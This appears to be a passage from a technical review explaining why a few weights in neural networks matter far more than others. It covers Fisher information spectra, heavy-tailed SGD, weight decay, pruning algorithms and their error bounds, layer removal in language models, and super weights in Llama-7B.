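Here λ_k is the k-th eigenvalue, v_ki is the entry for weight i in its eigenvector, and summing v_ki² over k gives 1. Each diagonal entry is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so the diagonal entries are spread at least as evenly as the eigenvalues. Both have the same total, but the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix, which is at least as large as the sum of the squared diagonal entries. The effective number of directions is therefore never larger than the effective number of weights.

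How much uneven eigenvalues make the weights' scores uneven depends on how the eigenvectors are oriented. If they point in random directions and the network is large, the effective number of weights is close to a fraction 1/(1 + 2/D) of the total, where D is the effective number of directions. This fraction is 95 per cent if D is 40. Even if only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the fraction is a third, and the top 0.25 per cent of the weights hold only about 3 per cent of the total score.

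In BERT, disturbing the top 0.25 per cent of parameters distorted the loss about as much as disturbing the top 40 per cent. A steep spectrum with randomly oriented eigenvectors can't produce scores that uneven. If the comparison is roughly right, some of BERT's most sensitive directions lie along single weights or small groups of weights, and an explanation of its tail has to account for both this alignment and the spectrum.

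### Before any training

The Fisher spectrum is already steep in a wide network with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) calculated in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* that as the width M of such a network increases, the average Fisher eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/M while the largest grows in proportion to M. The calculation assumes random inputs and a fixed number of outputs. Its formulas matched simulations of 100 random networks for each of three activation functions.

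The formulas also give the effective number of directions, which Karakida and colleagues don't compute. With many examples it is

D = C κ₁² / κ₂²

where κ₁ depends on the average size of the activations and errors, and κ₂ on how far they overlap between different inputs. The width cancels out. If κ₂ is half of κ₁ and the network has 10 outputs, the effective number of directions is 40, whether the network has a million weights or a billion.

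The dominant directions arise because gradients from different inputs overlap. ReLU activations are never negative, so these gradients partly point the same way, and the shared part adds up across inputs. An activation function that is symmetric about zero, such as tanh, removes the overlap if the network has no biases and the inputs are centred and unrelated. The effective number of directions then becomes the number of outputs times the number of examples. Swapping the activation function in an untrained network is therefore a clean test of this cause.

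So a few huge eigenvalues in a trained network don't show that training created them. The calculation also doesn't show that an untrained network has only a few important weights, since the scores could be fairly even. It assumes, too, that the weights carrying errors backwards are independent of the ones carrying activations forwards, which isn't true of real networks.

### Inputs and labels

Physicists call a model "sloppy" if its behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on most others. In a typical sloppy model, each Fisher eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, and the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of fitting a decay curve with a sum of exponentials, such as exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t).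 If the two decay rates are equal, raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the curve almost unchanged. The Fisher matrix is then a multiple of [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so the data determine the sum of the rates much better than their difference.

Transtrum and colleagues also warn that the eigenvalues depend on the units. Measuring a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz multiplies its row and column of the matrix by 1,000 without changing any prediction. Rescaling a ReLU unit in a neural network likewise changes the eigenvalues but not the predictions.

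Some of the sloppiness in neural networks comes from the data. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) examined the pixels of CIFAR-10, BERT's internal representations of text, and recordings of birds. In all three, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix covered a very large range and were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. The inputs vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest.

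Mao and colleagues then analysed linear models, where the effect of the input eigenvalues on training is easy to follow. Each training step multiplies the error along the i-th direction of the input by 1 − αλ_i, where α is the learning rate and λ_i is the eigenvalue for that direction. Suppose λ_i = exp(−(i − 1)c). A direction is mostly learned once αλ_i times the number of steps exceeds 1. With c = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and 2,000 steps, the model learns about seven directions, and ten times as many steps would add only two or three. They show that training explores fewer dimensions if the input eigenvalues fall faster, if training is shorter, or if the initial weights are small compared with the true ones.

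Deep networks behave similarly, although they are flexible enough to fit random labels. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 0.6 million to 50 million weights on CIFAR-10 in many different ways, and found that 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent of the structure in the distances between the models' predictions. The predictions of linear models moved along similar paths. They conclude that training is low-dimensional because of the task, not because the network lacks flexibility.

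None of this makes the scores of individual weights uneven. In a linear model with squared error, the Fisher matrix is the input correlation matrix, and a weight's score is the mean square of the pixel it multiplies. Two neighbouring pixels, each with a mean square of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them give eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, but both weights have a score of 1. In photographs, all pixels have a broadly similar mean square, so the scores would be fairly even despite the steep spectrum. Handwritten digits are an exception because some of their pixels are always blank.

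One could separate the two effects by training one linear model on the raw pixels and another on the principal components of the same images. Principal components are the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most variation to least, and switching to them only rotates the input. If the initial weights matched, both models would make the same predictions throughout training. But in the second model, each weight's score would equal an eigenvalue, so most of the weights would have almost no influence.

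The Fisher eigenvalues also depend on the labels. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) tracked these eigenvalues in ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, while it learned CIFAR-10 perfectly. There were about as many large eigenvalues as classes. During training, the middle of the spectrum emptied and small eigenvalues became more common, until the spectrum was nearly even on a logarithmic scale. When they repeated the training with shuffled labels, the network still reached perfect accuracy, but the moderate and large eigenvalues became more common and the very smallest became rarer.

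Since the images and the network were the same in both runs, input statistics can't explain the difference. Confidence may explain part of it, because a network that has memorised random labels is unsure about images it hasn't seen, and Fisher information is higher where a classifier is unsure. Comparing the two networks on their training images, at the same average confidence, would remove this effect.

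Bauer and colleagues stress that the weak directions generally don't line up with single components. Another of their examples, a model of gene regulation in fruit-fly embryos, is sloppy, but removing a gene would still do damage even after readjusting all the other parameters.

### Counting the examples

With few enough examples, moving the weights in most directions has no effect on the predictions for those examples. Each example adds one gradient per class to the Fisher matrix. These gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities, add up to zero, so with C classes at most C − 1 are independent. With N examples, the matrix therefore has at most N(C − 1) non-zero eigenvalues. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so the limit is 450,000. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at least about 96 per cent of the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix on the training set are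 exactly zero.

This limit doesn't explain the steep spectrum of the smaller ResNet20, which has fewer than 450,000 parameters, so the limit allows all its eigenvalues to be non-zero. The limit also doesn't apply to single weights. A million-by-million matrix of ones has only one non-zero eigenvalue, but none of its weights has a score of zero. A weight's score is zero only if its gradient is zero for every example and class.

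For language models, the limit is far too high to matter. Each token in the training text counts as an example, and the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. Ding lists LLaMA-3-8B as trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, so even if each token added only one direction, the limit would be almost 2,000 times the model's 8 billion weights.

Language models nevertheless have steep spectra. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a 2026 paper, reports that in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues of the output's Fisher information fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank between ranks 2 and 80. Their rate of decline closely follows how unevenly each model distributes probability over tokens. This suggests that the statistics of language are a cause, though the evidence again concerns directions, not single weights.

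The number of gradients used to estimate the empirical Fisher matrix limits how many non-zero eigenvalues the estimate can have, and this affects the measured spectrum. An estimate from 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, with one gradient per token, has at most 262,144 non-zero eigenvalues. For an 8-billion-weight model, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues would therefore be zero regardless of the model. With one gradient per sequence, at most 128 would be non-zero. To check a spectrum, one should add examples until its shape stops changing, as Bauer and colleagues did. Their estimate used 1,500 images and could have at most 13,500 non-zero eigenvalues.

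### Noisy training

Training can also affect the sizes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so each step multiplies the distance between a weight and its best value by a random factor. Suppose this factor is 2 in one step out of five and 1/2 in the others, and every step also adds a small random push. The distance usually shrinks, but a run of doublings occasionally makes it very large. In the long run, the distribution of the distance has a power-law tail, and alpha is the positive value for which the average of the factor raised to the power alpha equals 1. Alpha is 2 in this example. If the doubling happens in one step out of three, alpha falls to 1 and the tail is much heavier. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes large factors more common.

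Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used this idea to explain why large networks are easy to prune. They assumed that, as the network grows and training continues, the weights in a layer become independent of one another and follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, with an alpha below 2. A few weights then dominate the total. They proved that pruning all but the largest weights causes an arbitrarily small relative error in a large enough network, whatever fixed fraction of the weights one keeps.

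Barsbey and colleagues assume that trained weights are heavy-tailed and independent, but they didn't prove that ordinary training produces such weights. Earlier proofs covered the two properties separately, with heavy tails in linear regression and independence in networks whose weights have a finite variance. Barsbey and colleagues note that weak dependence would be enough instead of full independence.

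Barsbey and colleagues trained two fully connected networks and a convolutional network, with between 9 and 27 million parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used no momentum, batch normalisation, dropout or explicit regularisation. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size gave lower estimates of alpha, and the networks with lower estimates kept more of their accuracy when small weights were deleted. Removing whole units from the fully connected networks worked poorly.

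These results support a link between noisy training and pruning, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The estimates of alpha assume a particular family of distributions and, like the Hill estimator, produce a number even when that assumption is wrong. Barsbey and colleagues also averaged them over layers, which they admit has no clear theoretical meaning. For one convolutional layer they present as representative, alpha was about 1.95. In this family an alpha of 2 is a normal distribution, so the layer's weights are close to normally distributed apart from rare extreme values. If alpha really is 1.95, the theorem takes effect very slowly as layers grow. The tail's contribution to the average squared weight eventually grows as the size of the layer to the power 0.026, so the layer would have to be about half a trillion times larger to double it.

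Wan, Barsbey and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, describe the earlier assumptions as unverifiable. They add heavy-tailed noise to the weights at every training step and prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, most of the units can then be removed if the layer is wide enough. In their experiments, the added noise made several kinds of network easier to prune, with a slight loss of accuracy. These results show that heavy-tailed noise is enough to make a network compressible, but not that ordinary training produces such noise.

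Evidence from large models suggests otherwise. The individual entries of modern trained weight matrices aren't heavy-tailed, and Hodgkinson and colleagues note that the repeated-multiplication mechanism seems to appear mainly when training is chaotic. The feed-forward weights in the 12 language models Ding studied also stayed close to their initial distribution. But Ding's fit leaves out the largest weights, where an alpha of 1.95 would be visible, and Ding does observe isolated weights in the extreme tail.

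These findings may be compatible. Ding cites Fortuin and colleagues, who found heavy-tailed weights in fully connected networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. Barsbey and colleagues studied the same kind of network, without regularisation, and such networks are very different from a modern language model.

A stronger test would be to train the same network at several ratios of learning rate to batch size, stop every run at the same loss, and compare the sensitivity scores as well as the weight sizes. Heavy-tailed weights would normally make the deletion scores heavy-tailed too, since squaring the weights halves alpha. But if the loss is flatter around the larger weights, that could partly offset the effect of their size.

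### Weight decay, inactive units and duplicate units

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Suppose the loss is quadratic in a weight, with curvature h and its minimum at a weight of 1, and that decay adds a penalty of half the squared weight times 0.01. The weight settles at h/(h + 0.01). With a curvature of 1 it ends up at 0.99, but with a curvature of 0.0001 it ends up at only 0.0099. The deletion score is half the curvature times the squared weight:

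| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.0001 | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without decay | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 10,000 |
| Score with decay | 0.49 | 0.0000000049 | 100 million |

Weight decay therefore widens the gap between strong and weak weights, almost entirely by making the weak ones weaker. It can explain why a large share of the weights has almost no influence, but it barely changes the upper tail. Training from the same initial weights with and without decay can isolate its effect. Barsbey and colleagues trained their networks without decay, and some were still easy to prune, so decay can't be a necessary cause.

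Weights into or out of an inactive unit score exactly zero. If a ReLU unit's sum is negative for every calibration input, its incoming weights have no gradient and its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero. If 10 per cent of the units in each of two neighbouring layers are inactive, 19 per cent of the weights between them score zero. In a Qwen language model, Ding found an unusual group of very small weights in an early feed-forward block and traced much of it to whole internal units that training had suppressed. Running a larger and more varied set of inputs through a ReLU network distinguishes units that are always off from those that respond only to rare inputs.

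Duplicate units divide one unit's effect among several sets of weights. If a network has k copies of a unit, each with the original incoming weights and 1/k of the original outgoing weight, it computes the same function as it would with one unit. But each weight's score, its squared value times its Fisher information, is smaller by a factor of k². With ten copies, each weight has a hundredth of the score it would have in a single unit. If some features have many copies and others have only one, the scores are uneven even if all the features are equally important.

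Real networks form approximate copies. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of convolutional image classifiers of different widths. In the widest ones, the units tended to split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. A random subset of units could fit the training data perfectly by itself if it was larger than the smallest width at which a whole network could. Beyond that size, the subset's test error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of units, as it would if extra units mainly averaged out noise.

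The copies appeared only when the network had regularisation and reached zero training error. Width alone therefore doesn't produce them, so varying regularisation and width separately is a good way to test for this cause. Large language models don't fit their training text perfectly, so it is unclear whether they form copies in the same way.

### Theories of heavy-tailed weight spectra

Hodgkinson and colleagues try to explain why the spectra of trained networks are heavy-tailed when the individual weights aren't. In their random-matrix model, structure in the network makes the eigenvalues repel one another less, which lets some grow much larger than the rest. Complex correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and eigenvectors that are more restricted in orientation than random ones all increase this effect. They reject the idea that the spectra simply inherit their shape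 from the data, because different architectures trained on the same data would then have similar power laws, and those architectures don't.

The theory models the Hessian and the neural tangent kernel as well as weight matrices. The kernel is a matrix that measures how much the gradients from different examples overlap, and for squared error it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix, up to a constant. Hodgkinson and colleagues checked part of the predicted shape of the spectrum on kernels from three image classifiers, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for each. The theory is therefore partly about sensitivity, but to changes along directions in parameter space, which can combine many weights. The restricted eigenvectors would make single weights stand out only if the favoured orientations concentrated each eigenvector on a few weights, and the heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't by itself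 imply that.

Wilson and colleagues' more recent theory is even less informative about single weights, because it uses only the singular values of the final layer's weight matrix. Rotating that matrix can completely change its individual entries without changing the predicted quality. The theory may be right about which models perform well, but it can't explain why a few weights in a model matter more than the rest.

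Measuring the leading Fisher eigenvectors would connect these theories to single weights. The effective number of weights in an eigenvector of length 1 is one divided by the sum of the fourth powers of its entries. For a randomly oriented eigenvector, this number is about a third of all the weights. If it were only a few thousand out of a billion for the leading eigenvectors of a trained network, the steep spectrum would produce a heavy tail in the scores. If it were hundreds of millions, the tail would have to come mainly from something else, such as uneven activations and errors.

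## Removing low-scoring weights

Whatever makes the scores uneven, engineers use them in the same way: they set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, which they call pruning. For large language models, Ilin and Richtarik describe a procedure that many recent methods share. It goes through the model one block at a time, where a block is one of the large repeated layers that make up the model:

1. Run the calibration text through the block and record the inputs to each of its weight matrices.
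2. Score every weight.
3. Set a budget, which is the number of weights each matrix may keep.
4. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero until each matrix meets its budget.
5. Adjust the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, or leave them alone.
6. Run the text through the pruned block and pass the results on, so that the next block's scores reflect the inputs it will really receive.

After the last block, one can retrain the whole model or leave it as it is, and then test it.

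Steps 4 and 5 are separate because choosing which weights to keep and what values to give them together is NP-hard, and nobody can solve it exactly for a real layer. Once the choice is fixed, finding the best values is an ordinary least-squares problem. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and needs no calibration text. Wanda uses the text but skips step 5. SparseGPT corrects the remaining weights one column at a time, from left to right. Thanos corrects several columns at once, using the joint correction described earlier. SparseGPT and Thanos also repeat the choice of weights as they go, because each correction changes the weights not yet processed.

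The simplest budget removes the same fraction from every matrix. In SiPP, Baykal and colleagues instead choose the budgets that minimise the total error bound over all units. If the bound for a unit is the sum of its removed scores, the best solution is a single threshold for the whole network, because if any removed weight scored higher than a kept one, swapping them would lower the total. Minimising the total assumes that a 1 per cent error is equally harmful in every unit, which is rarely true.

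### Why the scores limit the error

If all of a unit's weights and inputs are non-negative, setting some weights to zero lowers the unit's sum by the total of those weights' products with their inputs. On a calibration input, no weight contributes a larger share of the sum than its empirical sensitivity, so the share lost can't exceed the total sensitivity of the removed weights. The contributions can be added this way because the unit's sum is linear in its weights, whereas increases in loss can't.

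In the three-weight unit of the opening section, the sensitivities were 0.87 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.05 for C. Removing C therefore reduces the sum by at most 5 per cent. Adding the sensitivities of A and B gives a bound of 182 per cent for removing both, but the actual loss never exceeds 96 per cent. The bound is loose because A and B reach their maximum shares on different inputs.

To extend the bound to new inputs, we need to know that each weight's share comes close to its maximum on at least one calibration input. CoreNet, the earlier algorithm by Baykal and colleagues, assumes that each share comes within a factor K of its maximum on at least a fraction 1 − e^(−1/K′) of inputs. For any one weight, the chance that this happens on none of N calibration inputs is then at most e^(−N/K′). With K′ = 1, ten inputs are enough for all 1,000 weights of a unit to come within this range with 90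 per cent probability. If they all do, the error on a new input is at most K times the sum of the removed sensitivities.

The assumption is hard to meet for weights that respond to rare inputs. If a weight matters on one input in a thousand, K′ must be about 1,000, and the same guarantee then requires about 9,200 calibration inputs.

SiPP's version of the assumption doesn't work. It compares each share with 1 instead of with the weight's own maximum, and uses a constant C in place of K. Every weight's score is therefore very likely above 1/C, so removing even one weight gives an error bound above 100 per cent. The rest of SiPP's argument is valid under CoreNet's assumption.

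If a unit has products of both signs, the bound holds within each sign group. One then has to multiply it by the cancellation ratio described earlier.

### Keeping the top scorers or sampling

CoreNet doesn't keep the top scorers. It draws weights at random, with replacement, and the chance of drawing a weight is its sensitivity divided by S, the sum of the unit's sensitivities. It then enlarges each drawn weight to make up for the chance of missing it, so the unit's sum is correct on average. The number of draws it needs for each unit is

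m = 8SK ln(8η/δ) / ε²

where η is the number of units in the network, δ is the allowed probability of failure and ε is the allowed relative error. With S = 5, K = 1, η = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 11.3 and m is about 1,806. A unit with 1,000 inputs doesn't have that many weights. Some draws repeat, so if all the scores were equal, 1,806 draws would pick about 836 different weights. The formula therefore lets us remove about 16 per cent of the weights in return for an error of up to 50 per cent.

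The formula is very conservative. The variance bound in the same proof limits the standard deviation of the error after 1,806 draws to 5.3 per cent of the unit's sum, so an error of 50 per cent would be more than nine standard deviations. SiPP's tighter formula gives the same guarantee with about 560 draws, which would pick about 430 different weights if the scores were equal.

Sampling isn't always the better choice. SiPP has a hybrid version that computes the error bound for both methods in each unit and uses whichever is smaller. Here are two invented units with 1,000 weights each, the same S of 5, and the other values as before:

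| How the scores are spread | Weights kept | Bound if we keep the top scorers | Bound if we sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights score 0.049 each, the other 900 share 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 71% |
| All 1,000 weights score 0.005 | 500 | 250% | 45% |

When a few weights hold most of the total score, as in a heavy-tailed unit, keeping the top scorers is usually safer than sampling, which might miss one. When the scores are even, dropping half the weights lowers every sum, while sampling errors go in both directions and partly cancel. In their experiments, Baykal and colleagues tended to get the best results by keeping the top scorers when they removed few weights and by sampling when they removed nearly all of them.

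For a whole network, the guarantee is much weaker. CoreNet divides the allowed error ε by twice the number of weight layers and by the cancellation ratio of every layer from the current one to the output. With three layers and a ratio of 2 in each, the allowed error in the first layer falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, and m rises to about 4.2 million draws per unit, before a correction that increases it further.

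CoreNet performed far better in experiments than the theory guarantees. Baykal and colleagues pruned fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers and didn't retrain them. Keeping about 15 per cent of the weights was enough to avoid a significant loss of accuracy on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, while CIFAR-10 required about 50 per cent. These percentages come from testing and could not have been calculated from the bound. CoreNet also beat uniform random sampling in every experiment, so the scores did carry information.

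### How much a good score is worth

SiPP was also tested against simpler scores under two different schedules, and the results depended heavily on the schedule. In one, Baykal and colleagues trained image classifiers fully, removed a fixed share of the weights, retrained, and repeated the cycle. SiPP did about as well as plain magnitude on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SNIP did much worse, probably because the gradients it uses are close to zero after training.

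In the other schedule, they pruned untrained networks once and trained what was left. All the scores worked well when they removed few weights. When they removed more than 90 per cent, networks pruned by magnitude fell to 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, while SiPP's hybrid version matched SNIP.

Baykal and colleagues suspect that before training, weights don't contain enough information about their importance. I expect this is only part of the explanation, since it alone would make magnitude pruning no worse than random pruning.

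Initial weights are usually smaller in layers with more inputs, so one threshold for the whole network can delete every weight in such a layer and disconnect the input from the output. Repeating the test with a separate limit on removals in each layer would show how much of the failure came from losing whole layers.

A good score helps little when repeated retraining can make up for removing the wrong weights. For the same reason, a network that still performs well after heavy pruning and retraining is weak evidence that the score was good. The score matters more when the remaining weights are used without retraining, or when the network is pruned before training has made the weights' sizes informative.

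The retraining schedule can also matter a great deal. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, cut Llama3-8B to 5 billion parameters by alternating small removals with training on mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 54.7 to 52.5 per cent. When they made all the removals at once and then trained on the same data, it fell to 44.6 per cent.

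This doesn't show that 3 billion parameters were redundant to begin with, because the recovery data contained over a million mathematics problems and the intact model got no extra training. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-7B to 5 billion parameters and trained it in two stages. The smaller model then scored 34.2 per cent on a harder mathematics test, compared with 26.1 for the original. The training had clearly added ability as well as restoring it, so a fair comparison would give the intact model the same training.

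### Language models without retraining

Pruning without retraining tests more directly which parts of a model are unnecessary. Three recent papers remove different parts. *Dynamic Hybrid Sparse Pruning via Fine-Grained Sensitivity Allocation for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Zhou, 2026) removes single weights in a pattern that suits the hardware. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) removes whole layers and also attention heads, which move information between tokens. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes only whole layers.

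The table gives each paper's own method. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Removed | Perplexity, before → after | Multiple-choice accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Half the weights, 4:8 pattern | 5.7 → 7.9 | 58.5% → 53.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Attention heads, ratio 12.5% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention heads, ratio 25% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 67.3% → 63.1% |
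| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 layers | 8.5 → 42.0 | 67.8% → 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 layers | 13.7 → 27.9 | 68.1% → 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 layers | 12.1 → 37.4 | 71.2% → 52.8% |

Perplexities are comparable only within the same paper. On WikiText-2, the intact Llama-3.1-8B scores 7.71 in one of these papers and 6.24 in another.

The 4:8 pattern in the first row keeps four of every eight neighbouring weights. Unstructured pruning, which can remove any weight, gives better accuracy for the same number of zeros, but chips rarely run faster when the zeros are scattered. Sun and colleagues reported that removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 with unstructured pruning and to 8.57 with the 4:8 pattern.

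Li and colleagues brought the figure down to 7.85 by letting the pattern vary within each matrix while still removing half the weights overall. Most of the gain came from ranking the matrices by average curvature and letting the sensitive ones keep more weights, which alone gave 7.90. Without this step, their two ways of ranking regions inside a matrix gave 9.34 and 9.54, both worse than Wanda. They report no running times, so the benefit on real hardware is still unmeasured.

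Their results also show why some budgets have no effect on patterned pruning. If a whole layer must use one pattern, its density can only change in steps of one eighth, or 12.5 percentage points. Two earlier methods assigned densities that differed by only 8 points between layers, so every layer got the same 4:8 pattern after rounding.

Raw accuracy overstates how much ability a model keeps after pruning, because guessing alone earns points. Guessing would average about 36 per cent on the nine tests that Yun and colleagues used. With 7 of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B keeps 84 per cent of its raw score but only about two thirds of its margin over guessing.

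### Controls

Perplexity and multiple-choice tests can both fail to reveal serious damage. The pruned Qwen3-4B in the table lost less than one point of multiple-choice accuracy, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.1 to 31.7 per cent, and its score on a programming test fell from 75.0 to 54.3. This may be partly because errors accumulate in a written solution, but even if a solution took five independent steps, accuracy per step would have to fall from 97 to about 80 per cent, far more than the multiple-choice drop. Other models were less affected. For example, Gemma-3-12B, pruned at the same ratio, fell from 71.5 to 66.7 per cent on GSM8K.

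Perplexity can also rank methods in the wrong order. On Qwen3-4B, a version of Wanda adapted to remove whole components gave a lower perplexity than the method of Sok and colleagues, 18.5 against 19.9, but scored only 18.8 per cent on GSM8K. When Yun and colleagues removed 7 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a rival method gave a perplexity of 18.6 against 42.0 for theirs, but its average accuracy was 49.4 per cent, nearly 8 points lower.

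Comparing against random removal tests whether the score helps identify weights that can be removed with little harm. If removing random weights does as little harm as removing low-scoring ones, the network may be redundant, but the score doesn't help choose which weights to remove. The random set should take the same number of weights from each matrix as the low-scoring set, so that the two sets differ only in which weights are removed within each matrix. Several random sets are better than one.

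The main comparisons in the two layer-removal papers do not include removing layers at random. The closest substitutes are two baselines in which Sok and colleagues removed layers in order, from the front or from the back. For Llama-3.1-8B at a removal ratio of 25 per cent, removing layers from the back gave an average accuracy of 42.6 per cent, higher than every scoring method they tried, including their own, which gave 39.0 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, choosing layers by their average Wanda score gave 31.2 per cent, which is lower than guessing would give and worse than removing layers from the front.

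Comparison with a smaller dense model is a harder test. Qwen3-14B without 11 of its layers is still larger than Qwen3-8B, but it scores 52.8 per cent on the nine tests of Yun and colleagues, compared with 68.1 for the intact Qwen3-8B. In the tests of Sok and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B without a quarter of its layers scores 54.7 per cent, compared with 64.8 for the intact Gemma-3-4B. Removing attention heads at the same nominal ratio left Gemma-3-12B at 69.4. The smaller models had their own full training, so these comparisons mainly show which model is worth using and don't prove that each removed layer was essential.

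Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, ran this control on small networks whose training they could repeat. They trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST until all of them reached the same loss. They then removed the smallest weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent:

| Width, relative to the standard network | Weights before pruning | Share left | Weights left |
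|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 71% | about 17,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43% | about 115,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32% | about 622,000 |

The last column varies too much with width for pruning to reveal how many weights the task needs. The pruned version of the widest network has 26 times as many weights as the narrowest network had before pruning, although both had learned the task equally well. In one type of ResNet, pruning left between 53 and 55 per cent of the weights at every width. The share of weights that pruning can remove therefore reflects how a particular network's solution is arranged, and is a poor estimate of how small a network could be.

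Schoots and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Casper and colleagues switched off random units instead of removing small weights. In that experiment, wider networks did need a smaller share of their units.

### Resetting whole layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested the layers of a trained image classifier by resetting one layer's weights to their values from before training and leaving the other layers unchanged. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer did great damage, but resetting any later layer did little.

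Giving any layer new random weights, instead of resetting it to its initial ones, reduced the network to guessing. Training had hardly needed to change the later layers, but the rest of the network had adapted to those layers' particular initial values. A network may therefore still need a layer that can be reset to its initial weights.

ResNets are more tolerant because they have skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block unchanged. Many of their blocks can even be reset to new random weights without much harm. But resetting several blocks together was generally harmful, even when resetting each one alone was not. In a 152-layer ResNet, resetting all such blocks at once worked badly, while resetting a more carefully chosen set of about half the layers worked much better.

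Zhang and colleagues then trained the same network again, either freezing all but the first block of each stage at their initial values or removing those blocks, which make up 46 of the 50.

| ResNet-152 | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.5% | 31.7% |
| One block reset after training (average) | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| Blocks frozen, the rest trained | 9.2% | 35.8% |
| Trained without the blocks | 9.2% | 41.5% |

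The small network is almost as good as the large one on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, which has more classes and more varied pictures, its error rate is nearly 10 points higher than the large network's. Resetting one block at a time raised the error by less than a point on either task, so this test alone would not have revealed most of the difference between the two tasks.

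## Protecting the most sensitive weights and allocating precision

Deleting a single weight can ruin some language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such weights super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. When they set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights raised it only to 6.08. Deleting the one weight therefore increased the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, about 77 times as much as deleting the other 7,000 together.

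### How one weight affects every prediction

A language model represents each token by a vector, whose entries are called channels. Llama-7B has 4,096 channels. Its super weight is in the third layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The effect builds up in four steps:

1. Two matrices, the gate and up projections, each turn the token's vector into 11,008 hidden values. The block passes the gate values through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. At one position in the text, usually the first token, the product for hidden unit 7003 is unusually large.
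2. A third matrix, the down projection, turns the hidden values back into 4,096 channels. The super weight links hidden unit 7003 to channel 3968. Because both the weight and the hidden value are large, their product dominates the channel's sum. The result is a "super activation", which other researchers call a massive activation.
3. The skip connection carries this value past the later layers. They hardly change it, so it keeps the same size and position through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt.
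4. At the output, the model gives lower probabilities to stopwords, which are common function words such as "the", and to punctuation.

Deleting the super weight shrank the super activation by 75 per cent. Over 500 prompts, it also roughly doubled the probability of "the", and raised that of a full stop about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

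The super activation occurs at one token and probably affects predictions at other tokens through attention. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, even when none of them is useful. The surplus weight collects at a token with little content, called an attention sink, and this token carries the massive activation.

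But the super activation is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the super activation, average accuracy on seven tests recovered from 35 to 50 per cent, compared with 70 for the intact model. They conclude that the activation accounts for about 42 per cent of the lost quality. This is probably too high, because on two of the tests the reported accuracy after the repair equals the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other five tests give a recovery of 31 per cent. Perplexity fell from 1,211 to 721, which reverses only a tenth of the rise in loss. The super weight also has smaller effects on its channel for every token, and these seem to matter too.

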